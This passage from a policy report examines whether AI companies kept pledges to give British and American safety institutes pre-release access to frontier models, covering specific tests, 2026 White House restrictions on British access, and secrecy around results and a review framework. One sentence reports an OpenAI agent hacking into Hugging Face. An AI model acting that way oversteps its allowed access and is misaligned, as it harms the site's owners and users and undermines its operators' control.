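Google might defend the phrase "development process" by pointing out that it kept changing the model until the final version in June. The Future of Life Institute's comparison gives that defence some support, because it lists outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro as pre-deployment. But the version it names is the 6 May preview, which came out six weeks after the public first had the model. By that usage, a company could call a test "pre-deployment" even if the public was already using the model when government testers received it.

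#### Did Google break its pledge?

Google did not break the Seoul commitments merely by giving the UK institute the model late, because the commitments never required companies to give any government a model. PauseAI accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of the paragraph on risk assessment, but of explicitly violating paragraph VIII, on explaining how outsiders are involved.

That charge is largely fair. Paragraph VIII sets no deadline, and Google did eventually explain the UK institute's role when a journalist asked. But it had not answered the same question in April, when the explanation would have been most useful, and its published reports still did not name the institute. Google could have complied in March simply by saying whether any government had tested the model.

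Other companies also released products without publishing a safety report at launch. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published its report 22 days later, and xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, told TIME that the group had singled out Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

The case also bears on the promise of "early or priority access" that Google DeepMind made to Rishi Sunak in May 2023 and Sunak announced in June. Access after release is not early, though it might count as priority access.

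### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

xAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute show how little a detailed account can reveal without names. xAI replied that outside evaluators had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks, before its own staff used the model widely, and that they had been able to use a version without safety training or filters. On paper, that was longer than OpenAI had allowed for GPT-5 and better timed. But xAI did not name the evaluators, so the answer is not evidence that any government had access. Its agreement with the US center came ten months after Grok 4's release.

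The same comparison found no mention of outside testing before release for Meta's Llama 4, which came out in April 2025. Meta has a more specific reason than most companies to give testers early access, because it published the weights of its Llama models and cannot take back downloaded copies or repair their safeguards.

Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes in May 2026 but did not name a model that either had tested or would test. Amazon develops its own general-purpose models, called Nova, but NIST did not include the company in either round of agreements. Amazon could still have given either institute informal access.

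The cases with enough public detail to identify a model are as follows.

| Model | Release | Who had access | Who disclosed it | What appeared in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | February 2024 | UK institute | Unnamed sources, to TIME | No known results |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | UK institute | Anthropic's model card | Scores in a later report, as a baseline |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | Both institutes | Anthropic; US AISI and UK AISI | Joint report, 19 November 2024 |
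| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Both institutes | OpenAI; US AISI and UK AISI | Joint report, 18 December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | UK institute, after release | Google, to TIME | Google's summary of tests by unnamed outsiders |
| o3 | April 2025 | Both institutes | OpenAI, to the Future of Life Institute | Some findings in the system card |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Both institutes | Quartz, from the system card | Short section in the system card |
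| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | Both institutes | OpenAI | OpenAI's summary |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Both institutes | OpenAI; Future of Life Institute | OpenAI's summary |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK institute | Future of Life Institute | Anthropic's summary |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | US government | OpenAI executive, quoted by Rozen | No results in the announcement |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | UK institute | Anthropic | Hacking results in the system card |
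| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | "The government", presumably American | OpenAI's president | No American results in the statement; later UK tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | UK institute | UK institute | Some findings, December 2026 |

### What the usual phrases leave open

"Shared with" means only that a company gave an institute a model. The company may have done so after the release, as Google's statements about Gemini 2.5 Pro showed, and the institute may not have had the time or staff to do anything with it.

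"Tested by" is firmer, since someone must have run a test, but the tested model may differ from the one released to the public. Anthropic acknowledged this by writing "near-final model", and OpenAI by writing "a version of the o1 model". The difference can matter a good deal. US AISI and UK AISI warned, for example, that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher on many of their tests.

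"Early access" does not guarantee that serious weaknesses will be found before release. The US center had early access to ChatGPT Agent and learned from it, but found the product's serious weaknesses after the release. Lehane's post about GPT-5.5 was more specific, giving national security testing as the purpose of the access.

The term "external testers" covers both consultancies that a company pays and government institutes, so it doesn't identify who did the testing. Only an institute's findings would inform a government. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it paid its outside evaluators for their time and that its own experts rated the severity of the evaluators' findings.

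"Before release" has become hard to define because companies now often release their strongest models in stages. A test of GPT-6 Astra, for example, could have come before the public release but after selected organisations had begun using the model. Ticong explains that Anthropic also sells one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 for vetted researchers. Testing one form reveals a good deal about the other's capabilities but much less about its safeguards.

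None of these phrases describes how a test affected the release. Brockman's remark about GPT-6 Astra is unusual because it does. But a government might ask for no changes because it found nothing worrying, ran out of time, or had no power to insist.

A company could remove most of this uncertainty by stating, in a few lines, the institute, the version, the dates, which safeguards were on, and anything it changed as a result. OpenAI came close to doing this in its September 2025 post. Surveys can also reveal details that system cards omit, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) included six questions for companies about outside testing before release.

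### The other signatories

Twenty-six companies signed pledges at the White House, at Seoul or at both, and three of them are known to have given the institutes early access to models. Most of the others had little to offer the institutes because they do not make models near the frontier.

| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| At least one named model went to an institute before release | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
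| Agreement with the US center, but no model named | Microsoft, xAI |
| Develop large general-purpose models, but absent from NIST's announced agreements | Amazon, Meta, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai |
| Develop language models that are mostly smaller, specialised or well behind the leaders | 01.AI, Apple, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, Salesforce, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |
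| Known mainly for image tools, data services or software built on other companies' models | Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability |

These categories are rough, and a company can move from one to another. Inflection was building frontier models when it signed the White House commitments, but Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

Criticising Adobe or Palantir for their absence from the record would be unreasonable. It is fairer to question the absence of Amazon, Meta, Mistral AI and the leading Chinese developers, but the lack of a well-known case does not prove that any of them refused access. An institute may never have asked, or may have tested a model under a confidentiality agreement. The company may also have mentioned the test in a document that few people read. The press did not report the test of Gemini Ultra for about a year.

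Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, told the Future of Life Institute that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to a Chinese ministry, had evaluated its models for "general safety issues". A search limited to the British and American institutes would miss this evaluation.

A government test of a model does not prove that its developer cooperated. The American center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that signed neither set of commitments, as Axios noted. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the center did not need the company's permission.

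## Which government receives the information

Every model publicly known to have gone to an institute before release came from an American company, but the UK institute had more staff and money than its US counterpart. It was testing unreleased models by early 2024, months before the US institute had an agreement with any company, and in late 2026 it still had about eight times the US institute's budget. However, it was the US government that had legal power over the companies. Britain needed the companies' consent, and in September 2026 it turned out to need the US government's consent as well.

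### The partnership of April 2024

On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, signed the memorandum between their institutes. They announced that the institutes would share information about the abilities and risks of AI models, work on common testing methods and explore staff exchanges. They also planned at least one joint test, but on a model already available to the public.

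The UK institute tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US institute, which did not yet have its own agreement with Anthropic. That autumn, the two institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The joint reports by the US and UK institutes do not show how much the two shared in private. For example, the UK institute left its biology results out of the report on Claude, and the US institute may or may not have seen them. An institute that only receives results also sees only what the other chooses to share, and cannot put its own questions to the model.

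Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, told CEPA in August 2026 that its partnership with the US government was "very robust". He attributed this to Britain's place in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries. The working relationship between the testers may well have been robust, but events over the next two months showed that this was a poor guide to whether Britain would keep getting the models.

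### The case for the home government, and Britain's reply

Meta argued in 2024 that an American company should answer only to American rules, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts both give a special role to the government of a company's own country. This role has practical advantages. The home government can act on a warning by regulating the company or restricting its exports, and it has fewer worries about showing its own secrets to testers.

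According to CEPA, the United States, Britain and eight other members founded an international network of safety institutes in 2024, and Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes. A company that had to satisfy all of them before each release would face many overlapping tests, so it might reasonably prefer to deal with one government and let that government inform the rest.

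Theft is another concern. Geoffrey Irving, by then the UK institute's former chief scientist, said in October 2026 that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). This is a good reason to limit who holds an unreleased model, but a weaker reason to exclude the UK institute, which has usually tested models on the companies' own computers without holding the weights.

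The argument for informing the British government is that a model built elsewhere can do harm in Britain. A criminal can use an American model to attack a British hospital, and British officials have to protect the hospital. CEPA argued that governments do not want to rely on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. Its best example was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in the spring of 2026. The UK institute was the only non-American body given access to assess the model's safety, and within a week it published a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure.

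Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company whose model could break into a water utility, is American, and that British utilities use the same control software. If Larkfield tells only the US government, British utilities stay exposed until American officials decide to warn the British government. They would probably warn an ally about something so serious, but they might spend weeks fixing American utilities first.

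The example is a stronger argument for giving Britain the findings than for letting it test every model. A prompt and complete American report would meet most of Britain's need. But the American center had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026, and Britain could not assume that private reports would be complete, so having its own testers was a sensible precaution.

### September and October 2026

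Britain had already seen that the US government could restrict its access to American models. On 12 June Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was blocking foreign governments, companies and individuals from Anthropic's most advanced models, which led Anthropic to cut off every customer. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, the British government asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance". The administration later lifted the restrictions, and British staff tested Mythos 5 that summer.

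Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. The model has looser safeguards than Anthropic's general products (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic did not give it to the UK institute, as the Financial Times first reported. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, described this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. That was probably not quite right, because Anthropic had reportedly released Claude 3 in March 2024 without giving the institute access first.

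In its launch announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. It did not mention the UK institute or say who had decided on the restriction. Asked about the model, the Cabinet Office, the British department that supports the prime minister, did not answer the question but said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

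The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not received the model, but said that it kept strong relationships with all the frontier developers and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico relied on one person familiar with the matter and one senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed Politico's report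 to Bloomberg on 25 September, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

The American official said that "they're American companies" and that the US government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. "US systems" might mean the models themselves, or the American computer networks that a model could attack. If it meant networks, the aim was a head start in fixing weaknesses, which is a real benefit when a model is good at finding them. Britain would be worse off, because its networks often run the same software and it would start fixing them later.

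On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Butcher, summarising the report, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. No American official gave a public reason for the change. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

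#### What remains unconfirmed

Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is the least certain part of the story. Butcher writes that an order from the White House prompted it. Stan and Koopman, reporting in September, are more careful, and both write that Anthropic "appears" to have gone along with the request. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. Butcher also dates the order to September, but Anthropic announced its decision on the 1st of that month, so the order could hardly have caused it.

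The request may have been made before it was first reported. The senior official said that having Americans review models first was "our policy with every new frontier model". OpenAI may have followed such a policy, since its president said that Astra had been through testing with "the government", and British testers could have had their turn after the Americans. But OpenAI's behaviour does not fit a complete ban on British testing before release. Most likely, Anthropic was especially cautious about the Mythos models, which the administration had put under export controls in June, and kept Mythos 5.1 within the United States because American officials wanted it there. No published document confirms this.

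It is also unclear whether OpenAI complied with the request. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and reported a second refusal by Anthropic. The other reports mention only Mythos 5.1. Once a model is on general sale, the UK institute can use it like any other customer, but it would lack the versions without safeguards that make its tests more informative.

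The claim of a reversal comes from one newspaper's report, but later events support it. The UK institute tested a pre-release version of at least one important model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, which launched in November. Nobody has explained whether the Americans must still receive models first.

### The US institute and the White House

The White House was taking closer control of the American testers while Britain was recovering its access. On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the US institute to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute about six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency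 officials to move to White House* (2026).

Cairncross runs the office that asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models from Britain. Under the reported plan, he would both oversee the American tests and have a say in when an ally could begin its own.

A White House official defended the plan to The Information, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The argument had some merit. Warnings about a dangerous model are of little use unless they reach people who can respond, and in the summer the institute's findings had apparently made little difference to the export controls on Anthropic's models.

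The Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November described a looser arrangement, in which the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe stages of the same change, but the AP did not name the office or confirm that anyone had moved.

Critics told the AP that the administration might politicise judgements on matters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts".

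The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute. It said Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his council of science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. In its reply, it did not deny the new reporting line or promise that the institute could publish findings the administration disliked.

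The AP's reporting does not show that anyone has changed a finding. The institutes were never independent of politicians, since the American one belongs to a department whose head the president can dismiss and the British one is part of a ministry. The main protection was publication, which let outsiders compare an institute's results with a company's claims or with another institute's work. An American institute that publishes nothing and answers informally to the White House lacks that protection, which makes British testing more valuable as a second opinion.

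### Goodwill and government pressure

In the spring of 2024, the main threat to British access was that companies would not cooperate. In 2026, a government could interrupt access even when companies were willing to provide it. OpenAI had tested its models with the UK institute for over a year, and there are no reports suggesting that it wanted to stop.

Nobody has shown that the September request was an order. In July a White House official had told Quartz (2026) that engagement with the government was voluntary and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". But Quartz also reported that OpenAI had accepted a government-curated list of users for GPT-5.6 only after federal officials pressed it to delay the launch. Anthropic had even more reason to be careful about refusing a White House request, because the Pentagon had blacklisted it and the Commerce Department had shown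 in June that it could halt the company's foreign business overnight.

Britain had no contract to enforce and no law requiring access. Its lobbying failed in June but apparently succeeded in the autumn. Its access now depends partly on how well ministers get on with the American administration, which may change its mind again. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not force a company to break American export controls, since the company could keep the model out of Britain instead.

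Denying allies access could also harm the United States. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued after the June restrictions that the administration had damaged its own plan to spread American AI abroad, because foreign governments want some control over the technology used in their countries. If allies cannot examine American models, they have more reason to look for alternatives. American officials would also lose the findings of a larger and more experienced testing team, unless their own staff repeated its work.

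### Does following such a request break a pledge?

A company that withholds a model from the UK at the US government's request does not break the White House pledge, which refers to "governments" without naming any. It does not break the Seoul pledge either, as long as it gives its home government the information it cannot publish. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic gave the US government that information for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was coordinating access with American officials and had developed one of its access schemes with them, but this does not show that it gave them its test results.

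The Seoul signatories also promised to explain how governments take part in assessing their models. Anthropic disclosed that only American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, which implies that the UK institute did not. The company would have better fulfilled the pledge by saying this directly and stating whether the US institute had tested the model.

The June 2023 promise is harder to reconcile with the request, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic made it specifically to Britain. They offered "early or priority access" to models and published no exception for American objections. Withholding one model does not break that promise, since the companies never promised access to every model, and Anthropic gave Britain others before and after Mythos 5.1. Only refusing Britain all special access would have broken it, and letting American officials go first is much less than that.

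The reason for a refusal affects how much blame a company deserves. In June Anthropic faced a legal restriction, and no sensible reading of a voluntary promise requires a company to break the law. In September it apparently faced only a request, which it could have refused at some risk to its business. The request reduces Anthropic's blame, but less than the legal restriction did.

The US government bears more responsibility than the companies under the Bletchley statement of November 2023, in which governments planned to share their test results, where it was safe, with countries where people would use the model. If the US insists on testing first, it should at least tell the UK what it finds. Neither government has disclosed whether the US did so for Mythos 5.1. The statement was not binding, and the US took part under a different president, but the companies could not have shared the government's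 test results on its behalf.

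## What the public was not told

The pledges let companies tell governments about risks in confidence, so keeping that information from the public does not in itself break them. An institute's silence does not break them either, because only the companies made the pledges. But the Seoul signatories also promised to explain how governments take part in assessing their models, and a company that conceals a government test altogether breaks that promise.

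Secrecy stops outsiders from checking whether companies kept their promises. The public may not be told the terms on which an institute gets a model, whether it tested a particular model, what it found, or what the company did about the findings. Secrecy is much better justified for some of these than for others.

### The terms of the agreements

NIST's two announcements of the American access agreements summarise the terms without reproducing them. An outsider who has only those summaries cannot tell:

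- how much notice a company must give before a release, or how long the testers get
- which models count as "major", and whether that includes models a company uses only internally
- whether the institute can publish a result if the company objects
- on what grounds a company can refuse a test, or the institute can decline one
- which other parts of the government may see the findings

The testers' right to publish matters most for judging the pledges, because if a company can veto publication, the absence of bad published results is very weak evidence that the testers found nothing bad.

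The public may not even be told that an agreement exists. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported in March 2025 that xAI had signed an agreement with the US institute. NIST first announced an agreement with xAI in May 2026. This may have replaced the earlier one, since the center had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, xAI already had an agreement with the government when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, but NIST had not announced it.

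Freedom of information law is the obvious way to get the texts of the memoranda with OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies, but the main request of 2026 did not ask for them. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), which the nonprofit sent to the Commerce Department and other offices on 7 August, asked for the White House's new framework for reviewing models before release, which companies were taking part, and what legal authority the government was relying on. The government's response to it therefore does not show whether officials would release the memoranda.

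Governments can publish this kind of document, as Britain did with its 2025 memorandum with OpenAI.

### Whether a test took place

The public learned of the UK institute's test of Gemini Ultra about a year late, and only through anonymous sources. That fits the institute's policy of using code names to keep information about a test within the testing team.

Companies have a good commercial reason not to have a model named before its release, since that would reveal an unannounced product and roughly when to expect it. That reason no longer applies once the model is on sale. When NIST gave its total of American evaluations in May 2026, it had reason to withhold the names of unreleased models, but it could have named those already on the market.

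The public depends mostly on companies to disclose government tests of their models. If a system card mentions no such test, one may still have taken place.

### What the testers found

The UK institute often withheld its results, and TIME reported that it cited security and intellectual property. UK AISI's account of its working methods gives more detail on the security concerns. Its staff handle information about how people could misuse AI, draw out a model's harmful abilities and remove its safeguards. Their work may also produce a more dangerous system than the one the company gave them.

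These are good reasons to withhold test questions and methods of attack, and they may justify withholding a whole set of biology results, as the UK institute did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They are weaker reasons to withhold a general conclusion, such as whether a model's safeguards held. The intellectual property argument is similarly limited, because the design of an unreleased safeguard can be a trade secret, but disclosing that testers got past it would mainly embarrass the company.

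System cards do not always include the institutes' findings. OpenAI's card for o1 mentioned the government tests but not their results, though the institutes soon published their own report. Readers got less information in 2026. Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American center.

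Transformer took this as a sign that the British testers were better. They may be, but the cards would look the same if the American center had concentrated on the models' abilities instead of their safeguards, or had reported its findings in confidence. OpenAI had delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, yet the model's card included no American finding that might explain the delay.

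### What the companies did about it

Testing makes a model safer only if the company acts on the results, and the public learns little about whether companies do. TIME found that the UK institute often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings. NIST credits the American agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements", but its announcement does not list the improvements.

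OpenAI's September 2025 account of fixing more than a dozen weaknesses is the best exception, and the company chose to publish it. Companies have much less reason to describe a weakness they judged too expensive to fix or left in place until after the launch. Even many such accounts could therefore make companies look more responsive to government testers than they are.

The institutes could correct that picture, but they depend on the companies' goodwill for access. Geoffrey Irving, then the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs." He thought this concern was hard to avoid while access remained voluntary. An institute that publicly criticises a company for ignoring its advice might not get access to the next model, so it has a motive to keep quiet even when publication would endanger nobody.

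### The halt in American reports

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the American center to pause its public reports on AI models while officials carried out President Trump's executive order of 2 June. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was reportedly among those who gave the instruction. The center would keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but she did not confirm or deny the report. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story.

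Later accounts relied heavily on that article. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, cited it in a letter on 26 June asking Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center publish its research where possible. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited the Journal and Transformer in a letter on 13 August. He asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain by 1 September why officials had blocked the reports and removed the May announcement of testing agreements. Neither letter cites an official order to stop publishing.

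The center's later conduct is better evidence than the repetition of one news story. In November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, in a story ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). By then the supposedly temporary pause had lasted five months.

The halt was only partial. In July NIST's website published a preliminary assessment by the British and American institutes of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Part of Khanna's complaint was that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which implies that some evaluations were still being published.

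The reports that Budd praised were also about a Chinese developer, DeepSeek. The last detailed public American reports on pre-release tests of American models covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, in late 2024. The center had therefore largely stopped telling the public about such tests well before June 2026, and the instruction made the center less likely to start again.

### The unpublished framework

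The June order also led to a voluntary framework, which the public cannot read, for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. Officials had finished it by 1 August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House confirmed the framework was complete but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that officials planned a public event to promote the framework but told a handful of companies on 4 August that they would not publish it.

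Even the companies involved may not have a copy. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web. But Axios reported that when officials presented the final version in August, they did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies were relying largely on memory.

People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios. The framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During a government review of up to 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

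Officials also encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions. The government would then test something close to the released product, but would have less time to respond to what it found.

In September, industry sources still did not know who in the government would review the models or how a company should begin the process. One told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies they would know when they were making one. The final text also included no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, although an OpenAI agent had recently hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

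#### Calls for its release

Critics from different political camps objected. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency to oversee AI, with its work open to public scrutiny. Semafor reported that in September prominent organisations from the left and right jointly asked the administration to release the framework, warning that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust.

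Secrecy may also favour large companies, as Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Stan noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, but the leaked rules exclude open models, so those developers may have lost little. A small company with a powerful closed model has a stronger complaint, since it might have to decide whether to volunteer for the process without seeing rules that its larger rivals have seen.

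Protect Democracy was also concerned that, without knowing the criteria or the participants, the public could not rule out that officials were favouring companies for political or financial reasons. The group sued four government bodies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director had refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There is no sign that the White House has published the framework since.

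Part of this secrecy comes from the order itself, which classifies the process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the order also requires confidentiality and nondisclosure protections for the models companies submit. According to Budd's letter, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A company could therefore submit a model without learning everything the government found.

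The Next Web reported that the framework as a whole is not classified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that the order did not require officials to publish the framework, but no reported provision stops them from publishing the unclassified parts. They could disclose who runs the reviews, how long the reviews last and which companies take part, while keeping the thresholds secret.

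### What governments and companies could safely publish

Keeping some test questions and thresholds secret makes the tests more useful. A company that knew the exact threshold for a review could try to make its model score just below it. Companies also need some confidentiality to be candid. OpenAI would probably have shown British testers fewer prototype safeguards in 2025 if every failed one had appeared in a public report.

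None of this requires hiding that a test took place, when it happened, which fields it covered or how the company responded. The joint reports of 2024 even disclosed gaps in the testing, and OpenAI's account described the general kinds of fixes it had made. Neither seems likely to have helped an attacker much.

| Undisclosed matter | Best reason for secrecy | What could safely be public |
|---|---|---|
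| Terms of an agreement | Protecting security procedures | Notice periods, models covered, publication rights, grounds for refusal |
| The fact of a test | It could reveal an unannounced product | The institute, model version and dates, from the day of release |
| Results | They could help attackers or give away the tests | Fields tested, general conclusions and the limits of the tests |
| The company's response | A weakness may still be open | Whether the company made changes and, once it has, what kind |

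Unfixed weaknesses are the hardest case. Publishing one could help criminals, but permanent silence would protect a company that had ignored a warning. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker a deadline and publish after it passes. An institute could do the same, although fixing an AI model can take longer than correcting a line of code, and a company that disliked the publicity could withhold its next model. Writing the deadline into the access agreement would make withholding less likely, because the company would have accepted the deadline before anyone knew what the tests would find.

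If Larkfield, the invented company whose model could break into a water utility, had told the government in confidence the morning after it discovered this, officials would have had six months to protect the utility before the model's release, and the pledge would have served its purpose. But if neither side ever disclosed the warning, the public would have seen the same release and system card as if Larkfield had told nobody.

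## Whether access counts as sharing information

Whether companies kept the White House pledge depends partly on whether giving a government early access counts as sharing information with it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough attempt to score the signatories, assumed that it does. It credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with government, because of their agreements with the US institute.

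### How the study scored the companies

The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each of the 16 signatories on every one, for a total of 480 scores. A company got one point if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. A zero can therefore mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence.

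Wang and colleagues used evidence up to 31 December 2024. They set out to use only what companies had deliberately disclosed, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company could then raise its score by publishing more. For indicators about a particular model, they judged each company by its flagship. For Google they chose Gemini 1.0, although Google had released newer versions by then.

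Two of the researchers scored every company separately and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is modest agreement for yes-or-no questions, since two people scoring at random, with about as many ones as zeros, would agree about half the time. The team blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, which suggests that it is often unclear whether a company has kept a pledge.

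The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the six members of the industry's Frontier Model Forum. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%.

Some of the averages are misleading. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, their highest score, but those whose flagship models produced neither got full marks automatically. Their lowest average was for protecting model weights, which Wang and colleagues give as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference matches the effect of giving three automatic points to Palantir, which does not develop frontier models.

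### The point for telling a government

Four of the 30 indicators come from the information-sharing pledge. All 16 companies had joined a forum for developing safety standards, and seven belonged to a forum that passed on sensitive information about risks. Nine shared information with other companies, and two shared it with government. Together, the companies scored 34 out of 64 points, or 53.1%.

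To get the government point, a company had to share non-public information about trust and safety risks, the abilities of its AI systems, or attempts to get around their safeguards. It had to share this information mainly for safety and through a "sustained and proactive mechanism". Senate testimony did not qualify because the companies had not initiated it and it was not ongoing.

The subjects on that list come from the pledge, but most of the other conditions are the researchers' interpretation. A company could therefore fail the indicator and still argue that it had literally kept its promise to "work toward" sharing. The indicator comes closer to testing what officials said the pledge meant.

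OpenAI and Anthropic each got the point for giving the US institute new models before and after release. Both points were based on NIST's August 2024 announcement, although the researchers had said they would rely on the companies' own disclosures. The exception mattered little because both companies confirmed joint tests later that year. But neither the announcement nor the tests showed that the companies had told the institute what they already knew.

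Google got no point because its documents mentioned conferences and other meetings but did not make clear whether officials learned anything there that was not public. Microsoft and Meta sold services to the federal government but did not disclose what information came with the contracts. Neither described a separate channel for telling officials about its models.

Meta claimed to have fulfilled the pledge by publishing material about its models' abilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues rejected this claim because they gave credit only for information that was not public. Meta's argument has some merit, since officials can read a public report and the pledge does not require secrecy. But the companies had separately committed to publishing reports, so the pledge to share information would add almost nothing if those reports were enough to fulfil it.

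### What changes without the point

If access did not count as sharing, no company would have shared information with government. OpenAI would fall from 25 points out of 30 to 24, and Anthropic from 24 to 23, level with Google. The average for the information-sharing pledge would drop from 53.1% to 50.0%, or 32 points out of 64.

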